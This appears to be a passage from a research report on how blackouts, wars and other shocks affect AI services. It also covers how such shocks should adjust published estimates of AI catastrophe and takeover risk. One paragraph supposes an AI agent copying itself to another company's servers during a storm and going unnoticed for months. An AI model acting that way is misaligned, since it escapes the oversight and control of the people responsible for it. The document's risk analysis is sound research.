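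Searchlight Cyber argues that AI improves everyone's ability to find flaws equally, so the outcome depends on how fast people respond. The company has an interest in saying so because it sells early warnings, but arithmetic partly supports the argument. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable servers are fixed every seven days, and attacks begin two days after the fix comes out. The average server is then exposed for about 8.3 days. If attacks began immediately, this would rise to 10.1 days. If a disaster instead doubled repair times, it would rise to 18.3 days. Once attackers need only two days, slower repairs therefore matter more than even faster attacks.

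Better evidence would therefore include the number of days between a fix's release and the first successful attack, and the number of servers still vulnerable by then. If that number of servers falls over several years and fewer organizations report break-ins, defenders are gaining an advantage. If attackers increasingly exploit flaws before a fix exists, as some did with PHP, they are gaining the advantage, even if companies fix a record number of flaws.

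Those figures would describe ordinary weeks. To learn about emergencies, researchers could compare how quickly organizations in a region hit by a hurricane install urgent security fixes with how quickly similar organizations elsewhere install them that week. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Researchers would not have to wait for a new attack, because urgent fixes now come out so often that one is likely to coincide with the next large storm.

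## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In some cases a shock harmed AI, and in others AI might make a shock worse. The cases also differ in how fast the harm spread and how good the evidence is. The table lists those with the most direct evidence first.

| Case | Direction of effect | What spread | How fast | What stopped or limited it | Kind of AI failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
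| San Francisco blackout | Power cut disrupts AI | Requests for human help | Hours | Waymo suspended service | Loss of function | Event |
| Virginia data centers | Data centers disturb the grid | Sudden loss of demand, voltage changes | Seconds | Spare room on the grid, quick rebalancing | None reported | Event |
| Strikes on Amazon's data centers | War disrupts AI | Physical damage, then failure of shared storage | 17 hours between the two UAE failures | Many customers moved to other regions | Loss of function | Event |
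| Gas and helium for Taiwan | War threatens chip supply | Missing materials | Weeks to months | Replacement cargoes, recycling, subsidies | None documented | Event, not yet over |
| Pentagon and Anthropic | War may weaken safeguards | Political pressure | Days to months | One court ruled against the government, another for it | Misuse | Event, but the war's role is uncertain |
| Cyberattack in an emergency | AI may worsen a disaster | Competing demands on repair crews | Hours to days | Landlines, equipment that kept running | Misuse | Attacks with little or no AI; AI tests without defenders |
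| Extreme solar storm | Storm disrupts AI | Loss of power, then lack of diesel | Minutes for the grid, days for data centers | Batteries, generators, moving work elsewhere | Loss of function; loss of control by conjecture | Model, plus smaller storms |
| Advice in a nuclear crisis | AI may make war likelier | Bad advice | Minutes | Independent forecasters, in 1967 | Loss of function, if bad advice counts | Experiments; the 1967 scare involved no AI |
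| War over Taiwan | War may slow AI or hurry it | Missing chips, political pressure | Months to years | Installed chips and better methods would shorten the delay | Loss of control | Argument |
| Climate and AI oversight | Warming may weaken governments | Lost money and attention | Decades | Unknown | Misuse, loss of control | Argument |

Only two rows show a shock disabling AI services. Three rows include loss of control, and in all three the claim is based on argument or conjecture.

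Part of the reason is that a loss of function is easy to see, because passengers and bank customers complain within minutes. If an AI agent copied itself to another company's servers during a storm, months might pass before anybody noticed, and investigators might not connect the copying to the storm. The systems that failed also had little ability to do anything worse. A robotaxi can block a street, but it can't disable the software that monitors it. The lack of a documented loss of control is therefore decent evidence about robotaxis and cloud storage, but very weak evidence about AI agents with access to other computers.

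### Attention, shared suppliers and buffers

Human attention ran short among Waymo's remote staff, the officials who tracked satellites in May 2024 and the volunteers who check flaws in PHP. Unlike diesel or helium, attention can't be stored. Companies also have little reason to pay for spare staff who would be idle on normal days, and in an emergency the same few people may be the backup for several systems.

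Equipment can be overwhelmed in the same way. The Register (2013) reported the EU cybersecurity agency's figures on the previous year's largest telecom outages. Failures at outside suppliers, mostly of power, affected about 2.8 million users per incident on average, while overloads affected 9.4 million user connections. An overload can reach everyone who relies on the same equipment, whereas a power cut usually hits one area.

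Shared suppliers and designs were the other recurring weak point. Amazon's customers could spread their machines over several zones and still depend on one storage service. Taiwan's chipmakers depended on one country's helium, and Virginia's data centers had copied the same protective designs. Shreedhar's *Blackouts and Byteouts* describes a similar problem at internet exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another. Many exchange points share buildings, so the failure of a few critical power nodes can disconnect several at once.

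Buffers such as backup power often worked, at least for a time. On April 28, 2025, a blackout cut power in Spain and Portugal for up to ten hours. *When the Lights Went Out* (Hohlfeld) reports that internet traffic at four large exchange points fell by 33% to 70% within minutes, then settled at roughly its usual overnight level. Millions of people had gone offline, but the routers and data centers at the internet's core were still running on batteries and generators.

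Hours later, the diesel generators at one major data center began to fail, and parts of the building lost power. This disrupted global internet routing more than the national blackout had, probably because networks have to find new paths when an exchange fails, whereas a home without power just stops sending traffic. An average over all sites would have shown that the buffers worked and hidden the failure at the site where it mattered most.

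### Why political routes are hard to measure

The cases differ in how precisely their effects can be measured. Instruments recorded Virginia's voltage dips to the millisecond, but nobody can measure how much a war hardened a negotiator's position. The war and the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic may also share a cause, and one case isn't enough to tell whether they do.

Political effects may still matter more for the worst outcomes, mainly because they can last. An outage ends when the power returns and the software restarts. A government that removes a safeguard during a war may never restore it, and AI systems may be much more capable by the time the war ends. Engineers also build parts to contain failures, such as circuit breakers and spare zones. The nearest political equivalents are courts and legislatures, which are slow. The first full ruling on Anthropic's exclusion took nearly six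 months.

Shocks can also strengthen rules, as happened for data centers after sudden losses of demand. Researchers could find out which effect is more common by listing the safety rules that governments suspended in past wars and disasters and counting how many were back in force five years later. Nobody seems to have done this with AI in mind.

### How often real failures cascade

Researchers have made such counts for physical infrastructure. *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2010) used a database of more than 4,500 serious disruptions around the world, compiled daily from news reports, and analysed the European ones up to June 2009. Fewer sectors started cascades than many models of dependency suggest, and the news reports rarely described two infrastructures disrupting each other.

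Van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2011) also used news reports in *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures*. They found that cascades are not rare, but that they mostly follow a few one-way paths out of energy and telecommunications, and that most stop quickly. The same five people wrote both papers, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

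Stergiopoulos and colleagues summarize such statistics and add that a failure seldom reaches systems four or five steps away. It tends to affect many sectors directly, because so many get their electricity and communications straight from the system that failed first.

Which sectors start cascades depends partly on the shock. In *Extreme flood and storm impacts propagation*, Diakakis, Besiou and colleagues (2026) found that cascades in European floods and storms most often started in energy, water and transport, while digital services were among the sectors affected. AI services, too, have mostly been affected by cascades that started elsewhere. If hospitals and grid operators come to rely on AI as they rely on telephones, cascades could also start with AI.

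Van Eeten and colleagues found that most infrastructure cascades stop quickly, and concluded that their findings weaken the case for more intrusive public oversight. That conclusion depends on the typical cascade being a good guide to the harmful ones. In Brummitt and colleagues' sandpile model, most avalanches are also small, and the rare enormous ones are the reason to worry. Regulators need to know how much of the total harm comes from the largest few cascades, which can't be inferred from how often cascades stop quickly.

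### Comparing the record with the models

The record fits a one-way chain of failures better than it fits Buldyrev and colleagues' model, in which two networks that depend on each other collapse together. But such networks can absorb damage up to a threshold, so years without a collapse are weak evidence against the model. Journalists may also miss half of a feedback loop, reporting that a blackout cut off phone service but not that the loss of service delayed repair crews.

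Many of the models also misrepresent power grids by assuming that a failed part endangers its immediate neighbors. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014) points out that when a line fails, its power divides among the remaining lines according to the laws of electric circuits, so the next line to overload may be far away. The paper also argues that more interdependence can reduce the risk of cascades, so models that treat failure as a contagion may be wrong even about whether interdependence raises or lowers that risk.

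*Infrastructure failure cascades quintuple risk of storm and flood-induced service disruptions* (Mühlhofer, Bresch and Koks, 2024) uses more realistic hazards, modeling the effects of 700 past floods and tropical cyclones in 30 countries. In the simulation, cascades caused 64–89% of the service disruptions, and in nearly three quarters of the events the disruption spread beyond the area that the flood or storm had hit.

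This can be true even when cascades stop quickly. Suppose a flood reaches the homes of 10,000 people and destroys a substation that serves them and 50,000 others. Phones and water pumps stop for all 60,000, so five out of six people who lose service were not flooded, even though the failure traveled only one or two steps. The simulated percentages depend on which links the researchers built into the model, just as the news counts depend on what reporters noticed.

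A large shock can also start many short cascades at once. *Cascading Effects of Common-Cause Failures in Critical Infrastructures* (Kotzanikolaou, Theoharidou and Gritzalis, 2013) extends a model of dependency chains to cover this situation. This is the more relevant case for a war or a solar storm, where how far any one failure spreads gives little idea of the total harm.

### Why studies of disasters find longer chains

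Bahmani (2026), in *How hazard-related disruptions become system-wide crises*, reviewed 43 cascading disasters and found much longer chains than the news databases suggest. The median length was six steps for moderate cascades and seven for the most complex. But Bahmani excluded small cascades, which alone could explain much of the difference.

Suppose 1,000 failures each spread one step, and after every step there is a 50% chance of another, so the average length is two steps. About 60 of the failures reach at least five steps, and anyone who studied only those would find an average of six. The comparison is rough because Bahmani selected cases by their overall complexity, not their length. Length was a poor guide to severity in the review, since the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

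Bahmani traces most of the failures to close connections between systems and a lack of backup, which together make up 73% of the review's 1,052 links between a failure and an underlying weakness. Some cascades also got worse because decision-makers couldn't keep up with changing conditions, even where they had sensors and plans. Both findings match the AI cases well.

However, one person did all the coding, and the review has no comparison group. Many cities with equally close connections and equally little backup may have come through storms without a cascade. If so, these weaknesses would be common in disasters only because they are common everywhere.

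### What the record leaves out

A database of news reports contains too few failures that stopped immediately, because a hospital generator that starts as it should rarely makes the news. This makes cascades look longer and more frequent than they are. Other omissions make them look milder, since companies may conceal a failure and reporters may move on before its last effects appear. It isn't clear which error is larger.

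Deliberate harm is also underrepresented. Bahmani excluded wars, terrorism and sabotage. In the 2012 telecom figures, attacks mattered far less than system failures, power problems and bad weather. Neither source would have led anyone to expect the strikes on Amazon's data centers.

The AI cases have a similar bias toward failures. Regulators asked questions about the San Francisco blackout, while the smaller outages that Waymo's cars reportedly handled well attracted little attention. A fairer test would be to list every sizable power cut in cities with robotaxis and count how often the cars caused trouble.

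Older records are also limited by their age, which better reporting cannot fix. Luiijf and colleagues' data end in 2009, before any hospital or grid operator could have depended on a large language model. The one-way paths they found may become two-way if power grids come to depend on AI.

There seem to be no recorded cases of an outside shock setting off a loss of control, but their absence is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose ten large shocks had struck while capable AI agents were in wide use, and none had led to a loss of control. If each shock independently had a chance p of causing one, the chance of getting through all ten would be (1 − p)¹⁰. This stays above 5% until p reaches about 26%, so a one-in-four risk per shock would be consistent with seeing no losses of control. Ruling out a risk above 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 such shocks.

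## How far an isolated estimate of AI risk can be wrong

Without recorded cases, we can't measure how much a war or a blackout raises the risk of losing control of AI. But we can calculate how large the effect would have to be to change a published estimate noticeably. The answer depends heavily on how low the estimate was and whether the forecaster had already allowed for the shock.

### What the published estimates measure

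Toby Ord's 2020 book puts the risk of existential catastrophe at one in ten from unaligned AI and one in six from all causes together. Both are all-things-considered estimates that allow for war during the century and assume people will respond to the dangers. Ord thinks the total would be about twice as high if humanity carried on as usual. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in *Extinction of the human species* (2025) that such figures can reasonably be regarded as partly guesswork. Ord says each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low.

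It is less clear which AI disasters Ord's figure includes. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* distinguishes five kinds, from systems that scheme to seize power to systems that work as intended but destabilize nuclear strategy. If Ord left out the last kind, a nuclear war that AI helped to start would count toward his estimate of existential risk from nuclear war, which is only one in 1,000.

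The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and 89 experts on various threats. Rose Hadshar, who summarized the AI results with the institute, reports the median estimates. Superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 0.38% chance that it would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. AI experts gave 12% and 3%. Superforecasters also gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity, so they are unlikely to have overlooked nuclear war when estimating the risk from AI.

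These forecasts predate ChatGPT and are now mainly of historical interest. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, so their record so far gives little reason to prefer either group's estimate of AI risk.

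In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the chance of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. For that paper, the audience of an event at Harvard answered a similar question, and their mean answer before the event was 50.5%. People who attend an event on AI risk are not typical, and the Harvard question also added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded". Anyone who took that word to rule out a war or a chip shortage gave something closer to an isolated estimate.

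*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that, in another result from the 2023 survey, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI that outperforms humans at all tasks arrives. This estimate assumes that such AI arrives, so it can account for a war that makes companies build it carelessly but not for a war that stops it from ever arriving. It therefore leaves out some of the shocks that lower AI risk and keeps those that raise it.

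The same source quotes a 20% estimate from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and a range of 10–25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Neither quotation gives a date or mentions war. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is much more explicit. It multiplies the probabilities of several steps, including a 65% chance that people can build the relevant AI by 2070 and an 80% chance that they have strong incentives to do so. A war could change either number. Carlsmith's overall estimate was 5%, later raised to more than 10%, and it is a lower bound because catastrophe could also happen without all the steps.

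| Estimate | What it covers | Figure | Does it assume no major shock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in 100 years | 10% | No |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | No |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% | No |
| Carlsmith, 2022 revision | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | Over 10% | No |
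| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% (median) | No |
| Bengio and Amodei | Catastrophe, loosely defined | 20%; 10–25% | Unstated |
| Harvard audience, 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 50.5% (mean) | Perhaps, for some people |

None of these is clearly an isolated estimate, so raising them to account for war would probably count war twice. A correction makes more sense for a model that follows an AI system from training to takeover while nothing else happens in the world, or for a forecaster who realizes they hadn't considered war.

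### Correcting an isolated estimate

Let a be the isolated estimate and s the chance of the shock. The risk multiplier, r, is the chance of AI catastrophe if the shock occurs divided by the chance if it doesn't.

Suppose a is 10%, there is a 30% chance of a great-power war, and such a war doubles the risk from AI. Out of 1,000 possible centuries, 700 have no war, and 70 of those end in an AI catastrophe. The other 300 have a war, and 60 of those end in one. That makes 130 in all, or 13%. In symbols:

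corrected risk = (1 − s)a + s × ra = a(1 + s(r − 1))

| Risk multiplier r | AI risk if there is a war | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 13% |
| 4.3 | 43% | 20% |
| 7.7 | 77% | 30% |
| 10 | 100% | 37% |

The estimate doubles only if a war makes AI catastrophe more than four times as likely. It would triple, reaching the edge of the margin Ord allows, only if AI catastrophe became more likely than not once a war began. Any smaller correction falls within the uncertainty the estimate already had.

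The right value of s depends on the period it covers. Stephen Clare's guess of one in three is for the years to 2050. Great powers have fought about two wars per century over the past 500 years. Clare calculated for 80,000 Hours that if this rate of 2% a year continued, the chance of at least one more in 80 years would be about 80%. With r at 2, an s of 80% raises a 10% estimate to 18%. But a war matters here only if it comes early enough before an AI catastrophe to influence it. If how AI turns out depends only on the next five years, a rate of 2% a year gives an s of about 10%, which raises the estimate only to 11%.

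The formula also works in reverse. If 10% is an all-things-considered estimate, s is 30% and r is 2, the risk is about 7.7% without a war and 15.4% with one. The 10% estimate needs no correction, but someone planning for wartime should use the higher number.

### Why low estimates are fragile

A high estimate has little room to rise relative to its size. Suppose a shock has a 5% chance of occurring and would make AI catastrophe certain. An isolated estimate of 10% would then rise to 14.5%, or 1.45 times its original size, while an estimate of 0.1% would rise to about 5.1%, or 51 times.

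| Isolated estimate | Corrected, if the shock doubles AI risk | Corrected, if it multiplies AI risk by 10 | Corrected, if it makes AI catastrophe certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.105% | 0.145% | 5.1% |
| 1% | 1.05% | 1.45% | 5.95% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 50% | 52.5% | Impossible | 52.5% |

The last column shows the largest effect that a shock with a 5% chance could have. For the lowest estimate, 0.1%, the shock would have to multiply the risk by 1,000, and there is no evidence that any known mechanism could come close to that. With a multiplier of 10, the estimate barely changes.

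But a forecaster who gives a very low number is also making a claim about AI risk after a disaster. The corrected figure stays below 0.2% only if the chance of AI catastrophe after the disaster is below 2.1%. A forecaster may reasonably feel sure that AI is safe while governments and power grids are working, but it is harder to feel that sure when they have just failed.

If the superforecasters had ignored their own 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe when they put AI risk at 0.38%, and if AI had a 10% chance of wiping out humanity after one, the correct figure would be 0.76%, twice as high. They probably considered that chance, but they may have given little thought to what AI would be like afterwards.

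Estimates based on a long record can have the same weakness. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a calculation, based on how long our genus has survived natural hazards, that they have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any year. The risk researcher Seth Baum objects that the calculation ignores how such hazards might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilization. The early humans who survived eruptions and solar storms didn't depend on a power grid.

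### Total risk follows different rules

Suppose the all-things-considered chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% and that of a nuclear catastrophe is 3%. The chance of at least one is then between 10% and 13%, however the two are connected. It is 13% if they never happen in the same century, 12.7% if they are independent, and 10% if a nuclear catastrophe never happens without an AI catastrophe.

In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) credit these limits to the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. They picture the two risks as circles of fixed size inside a square. The more the circles overlap, the less of the square they cover. So if each risk is held fixed, the total risk is lower when the two catastrophes tend to happen together than when they are independent.

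The limits are consistent with the correction, in which a link between war and AI raises the risk, because they apply to probabilities that are already correct. A forecaster who starts with an isolated estimate should therefore correct it before combining it with anything else.

Total risk is simpler to calculate when the shock is itself one of the catastrophes being counted. If the isolated estimate of AI risk is 10% and the chance of nuclear catastrophe is 3%, the chance of avoiding both is 0.97 × 0.90, or 87.3%, so the total risk is 12.7%. This calculation doesn't need the multiplier, because a century with a nuclear catastrophe counts as catastrophic whether or not an AI catastrophe follows. The multiplier affects total risk only for shocks that fall short of catastrophe, such as a limited war or a long blackout.

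Dependence has a much larger effect on the chance that both catastrophes happen, which is 0.3% if they are independent but can be as high as 3% if they are not. Ferson and colleagues note that in engineering, common causes often contribute more to the risk of system failure than random faults in individual parts. Two catastrophes together could also be much harder to recover from, since each would destroy resources that people need to deal with the other.

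A correlation can make dependence look weaker than it is. Suppose the risk of AI catastrophe is 10%, the risk of nuclear catastrophe is 3%, and their correlation is 0.2. By a formula that Ferson and colleagues describe, AI catastrophe then has a 44% chance if there is a nuclear catastrophe and a 9% chance if there isn't, so the ratio r is nearly 5. The highest possible correlation between these two risks is only about 0.53.

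The main entries on Ord's list, including one in 30 for engineered pandemics and one in 30 for unforeseen dangers from human activity, add up to about 19%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 17.8%. Ord's overall estimate of one in six, or 16.7%, is lower still, which seems to fit the idea that the risks tend to occur together. But Ord rounded the entries so heavily that rounding alone may explain the difference.

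*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median superforecaster in the tournament gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100. The separate medians for AI, nuclear weapons, disease and natural disasters add up to only about 0.47%. Dependence between these risks can't explain the gap, because the chance that at least one of them causes extinction can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. Either the forecasters thought that more than half of the danger came from causes that weren't on the list, or the gap arises because medians of different questions don't have to add up.

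### Counting one disaster twice

Suppose a terrorist uses an AI model to design a virus that kills a billion people. A specialist in AI risk and a specialist in pandemics may each have included this event in their estimates. If those estimates are 10% and 3%, and AI-designed pandemics account for one percentage point of each, the combined risk is 12% rather than 13%.

Under the tournament's rule, AI is responsible for an extinction that would have been extremely unlikely without its substantial involvement in the year before (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *Conditional Trees*). The virus would therefore count towards AI risk, but it could also count as an engineered pandemic. The one-year limit also excludes some slow harms. If ten years of AI-made propaganda destroyed trust in doctors and an ordinary virus then spread out of control, the deaths might not count towards AI risk.

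Outcomes, like causes, can overlap. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make this point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* about the three outcomes they distinguish: human extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. For example, an irreversible collapse might end in extinction a century later. Adding separate estimates for the three outcomes would count that future twice.

Multipliers can also lead a forecaster to count the same risk twice. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, treat races between developers as an amplifier of every kind of AI risk. A forecaster who doubles an estimate because companies are racing, then doubles it again because a war would make them race, counts part of the increase twice. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, warn of similar double counting with the spread of AI capabilities, which drives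 several of the dangers they study. They add that estimating each danger separately could also make the total too low, because dangers that reinforce one another do more harm together.

### When another catastrophe comes first

Medical statisticians talk about competing risks. A patient who dies of a heart attack at 60 can't die of cancer at 70, so a better treatment for heart disease may increase the number of cancer deaths. Likewise, a civilization that collapses in 2035 can't lose control of an AI system it would have built in 2040.

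*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) gives a 10% chance of a nuclear war between great powers by 2043 and a 70% chance that such a war would delay transformative AI beyond that year, for a combined chance of 7%. If a war that caused this delay also prevented AI catastrophe altogether, an isolated 10% estimate of AI risk would fall to 9.3%. The paper's headline claim looks far too confident after the progress of 2026, but its reasoning about war doesn't depend on that claim.

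Preventing the nuclear wars would then raise AI risk from 9.3% to 10%. It would still be well worth doing, because the chance of either catastrophe would fall from 16.3% to 10%.

The size of this effect depends on when the forecast ends. If a war delays dangerous AI from 2040 to 2060, the danger drops out of a forecast that ends in 2043 but remains in one that ends in 2100. Competing risks therefore lower a long-range estimate only if the collapse lasts for most of the forecast period, or if people use the delay to make AI safer.

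### How the error could be large

A single war changes most estimates only modestly, but a century may bring many kinds of shock. Suppose there are five, each with a 30% chance of occurring, and each doubles AI risk. If they are independent and their effects multiply, an isolated estimate of 10% rises to about 35%. (It would rise to 37% without capping the risk at 100% in the rare cases where four or five shocks occur.) These numbers are invented, and it would be hard to name five shocks that would each double AI risk.

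Shocks can also recur, and their effects may last. For example, suppose an isolated risk of 10% is spread evenly over ten decades, each with a 30% chance of a war. If a war doubles AI risk only in its own decade, the total for the century is about 13%. If the first war doubles the risk permanently, because governments never restore the safeguards they removed, the total is about 17%. The temporary loss of safeguards therefore adds less than half as much risk as the permanent one.

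The largest error may come from politics. Suppose the great powers are equally likely to spend the century in tense rivalry or in relative calm. In a tense century, the chance of war is 50% and the chance of AI catastrophe is 16%. In a calm one, the chances are 10% and 4%. War has no effect on AI risk in this example. The overall chance of AI catastrophe is 10%, but a forecaster who assumes a calm century when estimating AI risk will say 4%.

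In the same example, AI catastrophe has a 14% chance if there is a war and an 8.3% chance if there isn't, so r is 1.7. The chance is higher with a war because war is a sign of a tense century. The correction formula still works with this multiplier, because it uses only the two probabilities, not the reason they differ. But since tension is a common cause of both risks, preventing the war would not reduce the risk from AI.

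### Why it may be small

The most important reason to expect a small error is that most published estimates already cover everything that might happen. They may give shocks too little weight, but then the error is only the part they missed. If a forecaster allowed for a 10% chance of war when the true chance was 30%, and r is 2, the estimate needs to rise by 18% of its value, rather than the 30% needed if the forecaster had ignored war.

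Some shocks also lower AI risk. A war over Taiwan might do so if it delayed dangerous systems long enough. But increases and decreases in risk don't necessarily cancel out. If half of all wars triple AI risk and the other half cut it in half, the average multiplier is 1.75. With a 30% chance of war, an isolated estimate of 10% rises to about 12%. If some wars end AI development altogether, however, the average multiplier may well be below 1.

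Disagreement about the starting estimate is much larger than any of these corrections. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. The first estimate is more than 160 times the second, while allowing for a war that would double AI risk changes an estimate by a factor of 1.3.

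*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that framing a question differently substantially changes the answers, and that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. It also shows that experts can disagree widely on a fairly concrete question. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of them gave an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous problems in mathematics, while another quarter gave 30%.

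Still, a small error that all forecasters share can matter more than a large one that varies from person to person. Averaging many forecasts may cancel out most of the random errors, but it won't correct a shared assumption, such as that the century will be peaceful, however many forecasters are asked.

### Forecasts that could measure the multiplier

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of AI catastrophe that depends on whether a war, a solar storm or a long blackout happens first. There are arguments about the direction of the effect. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), for example, suggests that war between major powers would make cooperation on AI safety much harder and that climate change might encourage reckless development of new technology, but it doesn't estimate the size of either effect.

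Kempkey and colleagues came closer but decided against giving a number. They study civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of a great-power war. They break the risk that these conflicts lead to a great-power war or to catastrophic terrorism into factors, and judge which way each factor is likely to move. They consider the links to loss of control too speculative even for that, because any figures would give a false impression of precision. Even their more confident judgments concern only the direction of a change, so "highly likely" to increase can't be converted into a multiplier of 2 or 10.

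Their subject also raises a difficulty about s. In 2024 there were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946. A century without any such war is not a realistic baseline, and every forecaster's experience comes from a world that has them, so the useful comparison is between a century with more wars and one with fewer.

The available conditional forecasts mostly concern AI itself. Hadshar reports on a group of superforecasters who had given AI a 0.225% chance of causing extinction by 2100. When asked after the 2022 tournament to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, they put the chance of extinction at 1%, more than four times as high. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the later question asked about extinction from any cause, but they suggest that, for these forecasters, a shock that kept such AI from arriving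 would remove much of the risk.

*Conditional Trees* uses a method that would work for war. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their minds about extinction from AI, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecast. The researchers ranked the questions by how much learning the answer would change a forecaster's view on average. An event ranks highly only if it is reasonably likely and would change the forecast substantially, much as a shock matters in the correction formula only if neither s nor r − 1 is close to zero.

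The five highest-ranked questions cover topics such as AI that has already killed many people, power-seeking AI and the revenue of AI companies. None is about a war or a natural disaster. The experts may consider outside shocks unimportant, or they may have focused on AI only because the interviews directed their attention to it.

Researchers could measure r for a great-power war by asking each forecaster for four numbers: the chance of such a war by 2040, the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 if the war happens, the chance if it doesn't, and the chance overall. The answers would also show whether the overall figure is an isolated estimate. Suppose someone gives 30% for the war, 20% for AI catastrophe after a war, 10% without one and 10% overall. The first three numbers imply an overall chance of 13%, so this person left the war out of their 10% estimate.

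A fifth question would separate the effect of the war from that of the rivalry behind it: what is the chance of AI catastrophe if luck averts a war at the last moment but the rivalry remains unchanged? A forecaster who gives as high a chance here as for a war thinks the rivalry, rather than the war, makes AI dangerous.
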